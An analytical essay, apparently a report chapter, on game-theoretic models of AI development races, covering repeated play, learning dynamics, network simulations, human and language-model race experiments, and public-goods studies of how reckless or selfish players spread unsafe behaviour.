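Optimism about the danger is the only one of the four sources of recklessness that better evidence can correct. If new tests halved the standard deviation of the errors in the original example, the chance that a given developer releases the harmful system would fall from 16 to 2.3 percent, and the chance that at least one of five does so would fall from 58 to 11 percent.

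A developer that values being first at 2 points releases the system whenever it estimates the value to the world at more than −2. The true value is −1, so the developer releases the system 84 percent of the time with the old tests and 98 percent of the time with the new ones. Better evidence makes release more likely because the developer less often overestimates the harm by enough to hold back.

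Wanting to win can also distort a developer's estimate of the danger. Bostrom and colleagues note that a general bias towards optimism can cause harmful actions even when only one agent can act. If a developer's errors average +1 instead of 0, it releases the system half the time. Halving the random part of its errors doesn't change this, because the bias remains.

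## What mix of players keeps restraint stable

A company that holds back while a rival cuts corners can usually respond after seeing what the rival released, by dropping its own restraint and competing on equal terms from then on. The critical share worked out earlier doesn't account for this, because in that game two players decide once and never meet again. With repeated play, moderates can tolerate a much larger share of reckless rivals, provided that they survive the first time a rival takes advantage of their restraint and notice that it happened.

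### Playing more than once

In the shared table with S = −8, a moderate that meets a rival once can accept at most a 10 percent chance that the rival is a dominator. Suppose instead that the two play repeatedly, with a 90 percent chance of another round after each one, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. Dominators strike in every round. Moderates show restraint until their rival strikes, then strike in every later round.

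| The moderate's choice | Against a moderate | Against a dominator |
|---|---|---|
| Open with restraint | 4 in every round: 40 | −8 once, then 1 per round: −8 + 9 = 1 |
| Strike from the start | 3 once, then 1 per round: 3 + 9 = 12 | 1 in every round: 10 |

Opening with restraint gains 28 points against a fellow moderate and loses 9 against a dominator. The 9 is the average value of all the rounds after the first if both sides strike in them. If q is the share of dominators, restraint is worth trying when (1 − q) × 28 ≥ q × 9, so the critical share of dominators is 28/37, or about 76 percent.

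Repeating the game gives moderates more reason for restraint, even though their preferences stay the same. In a single round, a moderate who strikes needlessly loses one point. In a repeated game, the strike also ends a peace that would have lasted ten rounds. A moderate who trusts the wrong player still loses only 9 points, because they make that mistake only once. If δ (delta) is the chance of another round, the gain from restraint against a fellow moderate is (R − T) + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), which grows quickly as δ approaches 1.

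| Chance of another round | Critical share, S = −8 | Critical share, S = −98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 31% | 4% |
| 90% | 76% | 22% |
| 99% | 97% | 75% |

Peace can be rare even when the critical share is high. If 70 percent of players are dominators and there is a 90 percent chance of another round, moderates still open with restraint, but only 9 percent of random pairs consist of two moderates. All the other pairs end up fighting. The critical share only marks the point at which moderates stop showing restraint even toward each other.

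Repetition also reduces the number of players who behave recklessly. So far dominators have always attacked, but one that thinks ahead would prefer the 40 points from lasting restraint to the 5 + 9 = 14 from attacking a moderate that will retaliate. With the payoffs in the shared table, it would hold back whenever the chance of another round was above one in four. Even a player who loves being ahead may hold back. If it subtracts half of the rival's payoff from its own, lasting restraint is worth 20 to it and an attack is worth 11.5. It would prefer to attack only if it subtracted more than 72 percent.

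The threat to retaliate by racing does not deter a developer that considers the danger low enough to prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. It also does not deter a developer that cares only about the current round. The 76 percent limit therefore applies to developers that race whatever others do, and there should be fewer of these than developers that would like to win.

The results so far assume that a moderate can recover from a first strike. Suppose instead that an unanswered strike settles the contest, so that both players receive their first-round payoffs in every later round. Striking a moderate is then worth 30, only 10 less than peace. Trusting a dominator is worth −80, 90 less than striking it. The critical share is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent again, the same as if the players met only once. The critical share is about 45 percent if an unanswered strike is decisive one time in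 four, and 28 percent if it is decisive half the time.

For AI, it therefore matters a great deal whether a lead is permanent. A careful company that can catch up a few months after a reckless release can take the risk of trusting rivals it knows little about. But if the first company to reach some level of capability stays ahead for good, years of earlier peaceful competition give little protection.

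Moderates also have to notice an attack before they can retaliate, and a shortened test schedule is much harder to see than an invasion. If they need three rounds to notice that a rival has stopped holding back, the critical share falls from 76 to about 50 percent, because the delay prolongs both the attacker's advantage and the trusting player's losses.

Hobbes scholars have argued about repeated play since Kavka used it to bring reputation into the state of nature. Schaefer and Sohn object that an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma "doesn't predict war; nor does it predict peace", because a huge number of strategies can be equilibria. Here too, if each moderate expects every other player to strike in every round, striking is still its best reply, however long the match. The philosopher Jean Hampton explained violence in the state of nature by supposing that some players are too short-sighted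 to see that they will meet again. Schaefer and Sohn find no such claim in Hobbes, but it isn't far-fetched for AI, since a developer convinced that the next model will decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

In theory, restraint between two dominators should collapse completely if everyone knows when the last round will be. Both strike in the last round because there is no future to protect. Nothing they do in the second-last round can change that, so they strike then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Yet in many experiments, people who know exactly how many rounds they will play cooperate for a good part of the game.

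*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains this by making one player slightly uncertain about the other. In each round, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if neither does. A player who betrays a cooperating partner gets a, which is more than 1, and the partner gets b, which is less than 0. One player, Column, thinks there is a small chance that the other, Row, can only play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever the partner did in the previous one.

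This small doubt changes the behaviour of a Row who is not committed to anything. If Row betrays Column without provocation, Column learns that Row is an ordinary selfish player, and both defect from then on. To keep the profitable cooperation going, Row maintains the false reputation by imitating a tit-for-tat player while plenty of rounds remain, which gives Column good reason to cooperate.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, however long the game is. If h is the chance that Row is the committed type, neither player defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2h)/h rounds remain. This result excludes equilibria that could be improved for one player without making the other worse off. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and a 10 percent chance that Row is committed, the limit is 73 rounds, so the players would cooperate for at least the first 927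 rounds of a 1,000-round game. With a 1 percent chance, the limit is 703 rounds.

These limits are far from exact. If Column were certain of facing a tit-for-tat player, Column should defect only in the last round, but the formula would give a limit of ten. The limits still show that the number of rounds matters. If two companies expect to release only five or ten more generations of models before the race is decided, a limit of 73 rounds doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate at all.

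The deception can continue even after the other player stops believing it. Suppose that Column knows Row isn't committed, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row keeps up the act, hoping to fool Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because it benefits from doing so. Kreps and colleagues show that Row may keep up the act even when it knows Column isn't fooled, as long as Column isn't sure that Row knows. By this logic, a company's promise to develop AI carefully could go on restraining its rivals after they had stopped believing it, until somebody made their disbelief common knowledge.

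In a second version of the model, which is closer to Hobbes, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is a moderate, who prefers mutual cooperation to betrayal. Two dominators who suspect this of each other can cooperate until the last few rounds. This reverses the Hobbesian trap, because the suspicion that the other side may be peaceful restrains them.

The effect is weaker than with tit for tat, because constant defection is also an equilibrium and each player cooperates only if it expects the other to. The doubt must also exist on both sides. If everyone knows that one player is a dominator, its partner can be sure of a betrayal in the last round, and the argument that works backwards from the end applies again. A developer that announces it will race whatever happens therefore does damage that a secretive one doesn't, because it removes the doubt that would have allowed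 selfish rivals to cooperate.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory of Kreps and colleagues directly with people and found that it predicted the participants' behavior well.

### Players who learn from experience

Protecting a false reputation takes a lot of reasoning. The players in Vanderschraaf's simulations, in *War or peace?*, reason much less and only adjust to what has worked before. As Schaefer and Sohn describe the simulations, payoffs vary randomly from player to player, so two moderates may differ in how much they would lose by trusting the wrong person.

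Vanderschraaf calls this approach Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that injustice spreads by example. Hume added that a person who stayed honest among cheats would be the "cully", or dupe, of their own integrity. In the simulations, a few dominators do well at first, and the moderates gradually imitate them.

Vanderschraaf's own summary is that some populations end in peace and others in war, depending on the initial conditions. This is more cautious than Schaefer and Sohn's account, in which dominators are both sufficient and necessary for war.

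A simpler learning rule than Vanderschraaf's shows when a few dominators are enough to undermine restraint. Suppose that each moderate in a large population looks at the share of players who struck in the last round and strikes if that share is above its own critical share. Moderates differ in how much they lose from a needless strike (R − T) and from misplaced trust (P − S), and each loss is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10.

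| Dominators | Share who end up striking if moderates start out trusting | Initial share of strikers above which everyone ends up at war |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 11% | 47% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 12% | 100% | Any |

If dominators make up 5 percent of this population, they frighten only about another 6 percent into striking, and the rest live in peace. Once dominators exceed one in nine, about 11 percent, the whole population goes to war. This also happens with no dominators if more than half of the players strike at the outset, perhaps because they remember an earlier conflict.

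Suppose the cost of misplaced trust instead ranges from 0 to 90, while the cost of a needless strike still ranges from 0 to 10. With 1 percent dominators, the share who strike over five rounds is 1, 5.5, 27, 85 and 99 percent. Without dominators, a trusting population can stay at peace, but a few mistaken attacks would start the same rise in strikes. Schaefer and Sohn describe a very similar finding.

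If the most a player can lose by misplacing trust is at least twice the most it can lose by striking needlessly, any share of dominators, however small, eventually brings universal war. Below that ratio, a small enough share is harmless. Whether a handful of reckless AI developers would always ruin the peace therefore depends on whether the others are much more afraid of being overtaken than of joining an unnecessary race.

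Thresholds like these can also help restraint recover. In theories of revolution, they explain how a few open rebels can bring out a crowd of people who were each afraid to rise alone. Suppose 10 percent of players in the more relaxed population are dominators and 45 percent are currently striking. Without intervention, everyone ends up at war. But if persuading some moderates to stop brought the share of players striking down to 35 percent, it would keep falling on its own to 25 percent, even with as many dominators as before.

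### When the risk of disaster decides who is a moderate

These models assume that some players are moderates and others are dominators. The race game in *To regulate or not* doesn't need that assumption, because the technology determines how players rank the outcomes. All the players have the same tastes, and the risk of disaster determines whether they are all moderates or all dominators.

Developers in this game must complete a certain number of steps to win a large prize. In each step, a developer either follows safety precautions (Safe) or ignores them (Unsafe). Playing Safe costs money and moves the developer at speed 1, while playing Unsafe is free and moves the developer at a higher speed, s. Developers also sell products along the way, and two who finish together share the prize. If nobody has taken precautions, a disaster happens with probability p, and developers who took the risk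 lose everything they gained. In the simplest version, each player is always Safe or always Unsafe, and players tend to copy those who earn more.

In a short race the final prize matters far more than sales along the way, so the smaller amounts can be left out. Counting the prize as one point for each step of a race at safe speed, the average payoffs per step are:

- Both safe (R): 1/2
- Safe against unsafe (S): 0
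- Unsafe against safe (T): (1 − p)s
- Both unsafe (P): (1 − p)s/2

The speed s appears in the last two payoffs because an unsafe winner collects the prize after fewer steps. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, that is, when p > 1 − 1/s.

That is not enough to make safety spread. If half of the players are unsafe, a safe player earns (R + S)/2 on average and an unsafe player earns (T + P)/2. Safe play earns more only if 1/2 is greater than 3(1 − p)s/2, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). When p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), unsafe play spreads even though all the developers would be better off if they all played safe.

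The zone contains two problems, because T is larger than R only when p is below 1 − 1/(2s). The next table shows the ranges for s = 1.5, which means that ignoring safety makes a developer 50 percent faster.

| Risk of disaster | How developers rank the outcomes | What tends to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Mutual racing beats mutual safety | Unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | As in the prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe, though all would prefer mutual safety |
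| 67% to 78% | As moderates | Unsafe, unless safe players start with a clear majority |
| Above 78% | As moderates | Safe, unless unsafe players start with a majority |

A population can therefore consist entirely of dominators at a risk of 60 percent and entirely of moderates at 70 percent, without anyone's character changing. At 70 percent, restraint is still fragile, because a moderate does better by being safe only if no more than 18 percent of the others are unsafe. That limit is 40 percent at a risk of 75 percent, and it keeps rising as the risk grows. A larger gain in speed from ignoring safety has the opposite effect. If ignoring safety made a developer three times as fast, unsafe play would spread against everyone's interest at risks from 67 to 89 percent.

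These risks come out so high because a developer in the game can lose only its own winnings. In the earlier example, where disaster was nine times as bad as victory was good, restraint became possible at a risk of 10 percent. Harm to people outside the race would widen the range of risks at which safety is best for society, but it wouldn't give an unsafe developer in this game any reason to change.

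A long race is different, because sales along the way matter more than a distant prize. In every round, customers may find out that a developer has ignored safety and refuse to buy. The following payoffs per step use settings from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which studies the same game. Both cases have s = 1.5. The short race takes 100 steps, with a 50 percent chance that customers find out about unsafe work in a given step and a 50 percent risk of disaster. The long race takes a million steps, with a 60 percent chance that customers find out and a 30 percent risk of disaster.

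| Outcome for the player | Short race | Long race |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe (R) | 51 | 1.0 |
| Unsafe against safe (T) | 75.6 | 0.7 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 38.3 | 0.9 |
| Safe against unsafe (S) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the long race, a developer earns more by being safe, whether or not its rival is, so it is in effect one of Baliga and Sjöström's doves. It does especially well against an unsafe rival, because it gets the whole market whenever customers discover that the rival is unsafe. Fear of a reckless competitor can't spread in this race, because the best response to one is to stay safe.

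### Committed safe players and their position

In most of the models so far, any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues study what happens when some companies have many more rivals and imitators than others. They simulate populations of 100 to 1,024 players. Each player plays the race game with its neighbours in a network, adds up its payoffs, and may then copy a neighbour chosen at random. The chance of copying rises with the neighbour's lead in payoff, from 73 percent at one point to more than 99 percent at five.

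On a square grid, where each player has four neighbours, the results are almost the same as when every player is linked to every other. In scale-free networks, where most players have few links and a few hubs have very many, safe play in short races survives over a much wider range of risks. It does best when the network is also clustered, meaning that a player's neighbours are often linked to each other.

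The payoffs in the table suggest that this happens because being copied lowers an unsafe hub's earnings but raises a safe hub's. In the short race, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns about 3,020 points per step, but its neighbours soon copy it and its earnings fall to about 1,530. A safe hub earns little while its neighbours are unsafe, but its earnings rise to 2,040 if they copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of links, so that hubs no longer earned more than others, nearly all of the improvement disappeared.

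They then replaced some players with ones committed to playing safe whatever happens, starting with the hubs, the players with the most links. In short races where safety is best for all, unsafe play dropped sharply as they replaced the hubs. Replacing players with a middling number of links helped less, and the effect soon levelled off. Where there were too few committed players, giving them extra money or speed didn't make up for the shortage. Committed players made less difference in evenly connected populations, which have no hubs.

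In long races, a single committed safe player in the largest hub was usually enough to make the entire population of 1,000 safe.

In the long race, a safe developer already earns more than an unsafe one in every pairing, so the committed player's success there doesn't prove that one principled company could turn a whole industry around. Unsafe play seems to persist in these networks because hubs earn so much. A hub with 40 links earns about ten times as much as a neighbour with two, even if the hub is unsafe and the neighbour is safe, so the neighbour copies it. Once the largest hub is permanently safe, its neighbours copy its safe play instead. In the short race, each developer gains by being unsafe, so a committed player no longer has the advantage of promoting the choice that earns more.

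Committed players can also have an unwelcome influence. When the risk of disaster in the long race is only 10 percent, developers in the model would earn more if they all skipped the precautions, but a few committed players at the hubs still prevent this. Cimpeanu and colleagues count the result as a loss of useful innovation. People outside the race might prefer the safer outcome, but the example shows that a well-placed minority can prevail whether or not it is right.

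Cimpeanu and colleagues don't place committed unsafe players at the hubs. Since neighbours copy rich hubs, a reckless company at the centre of the network should be able to do considerable harm, at least until its imitators reduce its profits. Their players also can't be conditional cooperators. Each one stays safe or unsafe until it copies another player, so recklessness spreads in their model because it is profitable, not because players fear each other. In a real industry, it could spread for both reasons at once.

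### From a thousand players to five

Models are easier to analyse with populations of hundreds, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, points out that many models of cooperation through reputation assume groups that are large compared with the number of interactions. Leading AI companies instead have few rivals and meet them repeatedly, so the calculation for repeated play is more relevant to them than a simulation in which strangers rarely meet twice.

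When a moderate meets five rivals once, any one of them can do the damage, and S = −8, it can accept at most a 2.1 percent chance that a given rival is reckless. If there is a 90 percent chance of another round and all moderates retaliate after any attack, that limit rises to about 25 percent. Restraint would still be short-lived at 25 percent, because at least one of the five would be reckless about three times out of four. Moreover, a company that races to punish a reckless rival also threatens the careful ones, which may then respond to it.

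The same percentage of dominators can also have a different effect in a small group. In the more fearful of the two learning populations, 1 percent of dominators was enough to bring everyone to war. But five players drawn at random from that population will include no dominator 95 percent of the time, and moderates that respond only to attacks they have seen will then stay at peace. In the other 5 percent of cases there is usually one dominator, so each moderate sees a quarter of its rivals striking. The chance that all four moderates tolerate this is less than one in 1,000, compared with 48 percent in the more relaxed population, with equal ranges for the two costs.

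So restraint depends more on chance in a small industry than in a large one. A small industry may have no reckless company, but if it has one, that company is a large part of what the others see. The absence of a reckless company also helps the others only if they wait for evidence before they act. If they act on suspicion alone, as in the models of unravelling through reasoning, it doesn't help them.

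The network results are harder to apply to AI developers. If five companies all compete with one another, each has four links, so the network is evenly connected, and a committed player has less influence in such a network. A network with hubs better describes the wider industry, where hundreds of smaller developers copy the methods of a few large ones. Even there, the assumption that players copy whoever is richest is crude for companies with their own strategies, investors and lawyers.

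The share of reckless developers that restraint can survive therefore depends on how often the players meet, whether a first blow is decisive, how soon rivals notice an attack, how much worse misplaced trust is than a needless strike, how many others were already striking at the start, how dangerous the technology is, and who copies whom. Nobody has measured these factors for the AI industry, and companies may well disagree about the most important one, whether a developer that falls behind can ever catch up.

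## What people and language models do in race experiments

Researchers can't change the number of reckless companies in the AI industry to see what happens, but they can put people in a small race and observe how they respond to a rival that cuts corners. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han did this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a game based on the race model in *To regulate or not*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

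Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, position and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The table shows what a player earned in each round.

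| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. The winner, or each player after a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. In the 60 percent treatment, a player who had been unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. The loser could not suffer a setback and kept their earnings from the rounds.

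Within a single round, an unsafe move gains a player 1.4 points whether the rival is safe or unsafe, so the two players' moves are neither complements nor substitutes. If participants respond to an unsafe rival, it must be because of the prize, what they expect to happen next, or a preference for reciprocating.

The incentives look different over the whole race. The next table gives average totals for players who make the same move every round, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

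| Outcome for the player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against safe (T) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Safe against unsafe (S) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

In the 10 percent treatment, two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. In the 60 and 90 percent treatments, the payoffs match those of a moderate, with critical shares of 32 and 97 percent. But participants could also mix the two moves. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the prize. Even in the harshest treatment, that round carries a setback risk of only 10 percent, and a player who takes it earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe.

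### What predicted unsafe play

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's attitude to risk to predict how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants in both treatments played unsafe about 56 percent of the time, although the case for restraint was far stronger at 90 percent.

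Participants in the 10 percent treatment, which was added later, were unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two treatments was statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two, and the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other variables.

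To measure attitudes to risk, the experimenters had each participant choose one of six coin flips before the race. The most cautious choice gave 28 points either way, and the boldest gave 2 or 70. People who chose the bold gambles were no more likely to play unsafe than people who took the guaranteed 28 points.

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The most robust predictor of an unsafe move was that the rival had just made one. In their fullest model, its coefficient was about 0.6, meaning the odds of an unsafe move were about 80 percent higher. A player with a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after a rival's safe move would have about a 65 percent chance after an unsafe one.

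The size of this effect is uncertain. In the type of regression the researchers had planned, which allows some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. A coefficient of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. This smaller estimate may understate the effect, though. Strangers paired at random have no reason to resemble each other at the start, so if both members of a pair were unusually unsafe, one may have influenced the other. The model treats some of that influence as a lasting difference between pairs.

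The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just acted safely, a player one step behind was about 7 percentage points more likely to act unsafely, starting from an even chance. The effect was barely significant in one version of the statistical model and not significant in another. Among participants who had just acted unsafely while their rival acted safely, those in the lead were instead more likely to act unsafely again.

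### Contagion without risk-lovers

In the experiment, the rival's last move influenced whether people played unsafely, but their choices in gambles did not predict it, so unsafe play probably did not come mainly from people who like risk. This fits the idea that recklessness spreads from one player to another, which requires people to respond to what others do. It also suggests that a careful company might start cutting safety even if its managers don't like risk.

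The result is weaker evidence about the other sources of recklessness. Everyone knew the exact formula for the risk, so nobody could be more optimistic about it than anyone else, and the prize was the same for all. The experiment also didn't measure how much people enjoyed winning. Some differences between participants lasted, since those who were unsafe in the first round tended to be unsafe later, but the rival's last move had a much larger effect. A single choice between small gambles is also a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk.

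Responding to a rival's unsafe move also differs from preemption, because these participants had already seen what their rival did. The first round was the only one in which participants knew nothing about their rival's behavior. Many opened with an unsafe move, but that choice doesn't show whether they feared being overtaken or hoped to overtake.

The regressions also can't establish that one player's move caused the other's, because by the fourth round both players' choices depend on what happened in the first three. A cleaner test would look only at the second round. Players were paired at random and chose their first moves before seeing anything of each other, so a rival's first move was close to randomly assigned. If people whose rivals opened with an unsafe move were less safe in the second round than people whose rivals opened with a safe one, the rival's opening would be the likely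 cause.

Some features of the game make it easier to copy a reckless rival than it would be in AI development. A participant who is half a step behind and matches every further unsafe move earns 2 points a round instead of 0.6, and faces no setback while behind. A real developer that cut safety could have an accident even if it came second. The setback also harms only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that hits everyone. With only two players, a participant who meets a reckless rival also has no careful players to cooperate with.

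### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), seven language models played the two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, the human participants acted unsafely 56 percent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 to 83 percent.

They also sorted the human participants into four groups, based on how often they acted unsafely, their first move, and how they responded to the rival, their position and their own last move. About 39 percent were cautious starters, and 50 percent were aggressive starters who tended to reciprocate. About 6 percent reciprocated and tried to catch up when behind, and 6 percent were persisters, who tended to keep doing the same thing. The groups overlap a good deal, so the percentages are rough. The table shows where six of the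 models fell. The seventh, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, resembled the other two Gemini models.

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1–5 | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Catch-up | Persisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
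| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

For most of the models, copies of the same model play nearly alike, so a race among them lacks the mixture of cautious and reckless players that the theory is about. This limits their use as stand-ins for people. A similar average rate of unsafe choices doesn't make a model a much better stand-in. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost exactly as often as people were, but knowing its rival's last move helped little in predicting its choices.

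Pham and colleagues built a statistical model to predict people's unsafe choices from five facts about the race, and the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight. This supports the earlier finding, although both results come from the same participants. The model also predicted poorly, scoring 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, so even the best predictor leaves most human choices unexplained.

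Claude Opus 5's choices show that an unsafe move isn't always reckless. The model chose the unsafe move nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when the risk was high. At 10 percent, unsafe play was a reasonable way to score points in a game where nobody else could be hurt.

Instructions about risk could change a model's behaviour far more than people's behaviour varied with their measured risk attitudes. Pham and colleagues told some models to play an executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, whose risk attitudes were measured by their choice of gamble, average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent whichever gamble they chose. A company that let a language model make such decisions might therefore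 predict the model's behaviour better from the instructions than from the choice of model.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven they compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and varied the story describing the race. The story affected the model's moves when P meant safe but not when Q did, although the game was identical, and the model again failed the accompanying comprehension test. The seven models may have understood the game better, but nobody gave them the same test, so their choices are poor evidence of deliberate strategy.

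Two of the models, both from OpenAI, also played in races of three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither became steadily more reckless as competitors were added. But adding players also made safety less profitable. Under the formula for the larger races, when all players are safe, each earns a third of a point per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses a fifth of a point in a group of five. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more competitors from the effect of changed payoffs.

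In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When instructed to take more risks, it was unsafe more often when leading than when last. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because unsafe moves put players in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players who were already inclined to be unsafe. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

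### Free riders in public-goods games

Economists have studied mixed groups for much longer with public-goods games, in which each member can keep some money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone. Holding back from the fund is less serious than cutting safety, since there is no race to win and no disaster. But researchers can use these games to measure people's types and then see what happens when different types meet.

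Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, introduced a way to identify free riders and conditional cooperators. Each person states how much they would contribute for each average contribution the others might make. A free rider answers zero every time and is an unconditional defector in this game. A conditional cooperator contributes more when the others contribute more.

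Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used this method with 140 students in Zurich. They played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Each token put in the fund returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 but the group gained. The researchers classified 55 percent of the students as conditional cooperators and 23 percent as free riders. Another 12 percent gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, and the rest fitted no category.

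The same people also played ten rounds, with new random groups each time. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Fischbacher and Gächter argue that free riders only made the decline faster. Most conditional cooperators are imperfect, meaning that they want to give somewhat less than they expect from the others. If everyone aims slightly below the average, the average falls, and people then aim below the new average.

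Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation by simulating groups in which everyone had the same average preferences, contributing 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what they expected from the others. If everyone expects the last round's average to continue, contributions fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then to 2.8, and settle at about 1.7. When the researchers used participants' individual preferences instead, contributions declined in much the same way until the last few rounds.

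This simulation doesn't quite remove the free riders, because the average preferences include their zeros. Excluding the 23 percent who always answered zero raises the formula to about 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 times the expected amount, and contributions then fall from 8 tokens to about 2.8 instead of 1.7. So roughly five of the six tokens would still be lost without any free riders.

In a similar AI industry, each company would try to spend slightly less on safety than it expected its rivals to spend. Standards would fall even if no company were reckless, and removing the worst one would only slow the decline. AI companies may not behave like this. In a public-goods game, a contributor always loses money by giving, whereas a moderate developer does best when it and its rivals all hold back. Restraint should therefore be easier to sustain among moderate developers than contributions are among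 these students.

The mix of types seems fairly stable across studies. *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found that conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and that free riding was frequent. A replication in Russia found about the same share of conditional cooperators as the original Swiss study, but a different mix of the remaining types. But people can change type. *Conditional cooperation and group size* (Andreozzi et al., 2020) showed that the share of conditional cooperators tends to fall as people repeat the game, while the share of pure free riders rises. Someone who looks like an unconditional defector late in a race may therefore have begun as a conditional cooperator.

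None of these results show how much one committed free rider changes the others. To measure that, experimenters have to control who is in the group. In *One bad apple?*, De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) first measured participants' types, such as selfish or conditionally cooperative, and then assigned them to groups of one type or a mixture. Groups with more selfish members did worse because those members gave less and also led the conditional cooperators to give less. This second effect grew with the number of selfish members. In AI development, the first effect would correspond to direct risk and the second to induced risk.

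De Oliveira and colleagues also varied whether participants knew which types were in their group, and this did not change the results. In the models of hidden types, however, moderates who know they are among moderates should be much less afraid. The results may differ because people who can watch contributions from round to round soon learn what they need to know. If so, knowing a rival's type in advance would matter most where its conduct is hard to observe, as with safety testing inside a company.

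*The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* reports two studies, with 96 and 84 participants, of how a single uncooperative member, or "bad apple", influences others in a group. The first varied what people learned about the bad apple's contributions while controlling for the group's total, because otherwise people might simply have been responding to a smaller fund. The bad apple reduced cooperation both among people who generally favour themselves and among those who generally favour the group.

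Kerr, Rumble and colleagues found in *How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?* that the threat of exclusion was enough to stop people from copying a few uncooperative group members. The threat failed when many members were uncooperative, for example a majority, and it may work better in smaller groups. People in these experiments were tempted to imitate the uncooperative members, whereas in Hobbes's account they would fear them. An AI company can feel both temptation and fear, since a rival that cuts back on safety shows how much time this saves and also threatens to get ahead.

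### The missing race experiment

None of these experiments varied the number of reckless players in a race while holding everything else fixed. Fernández Domingos and Han studied pairs, so each participant had at most one reckless rival. Pham and colleagues varied the number of competitors, but all of the competitors were copies of the same model. De Oliveira and colleagues varied the number of selfish group members, but in a game that nobody could win by getting ahead.

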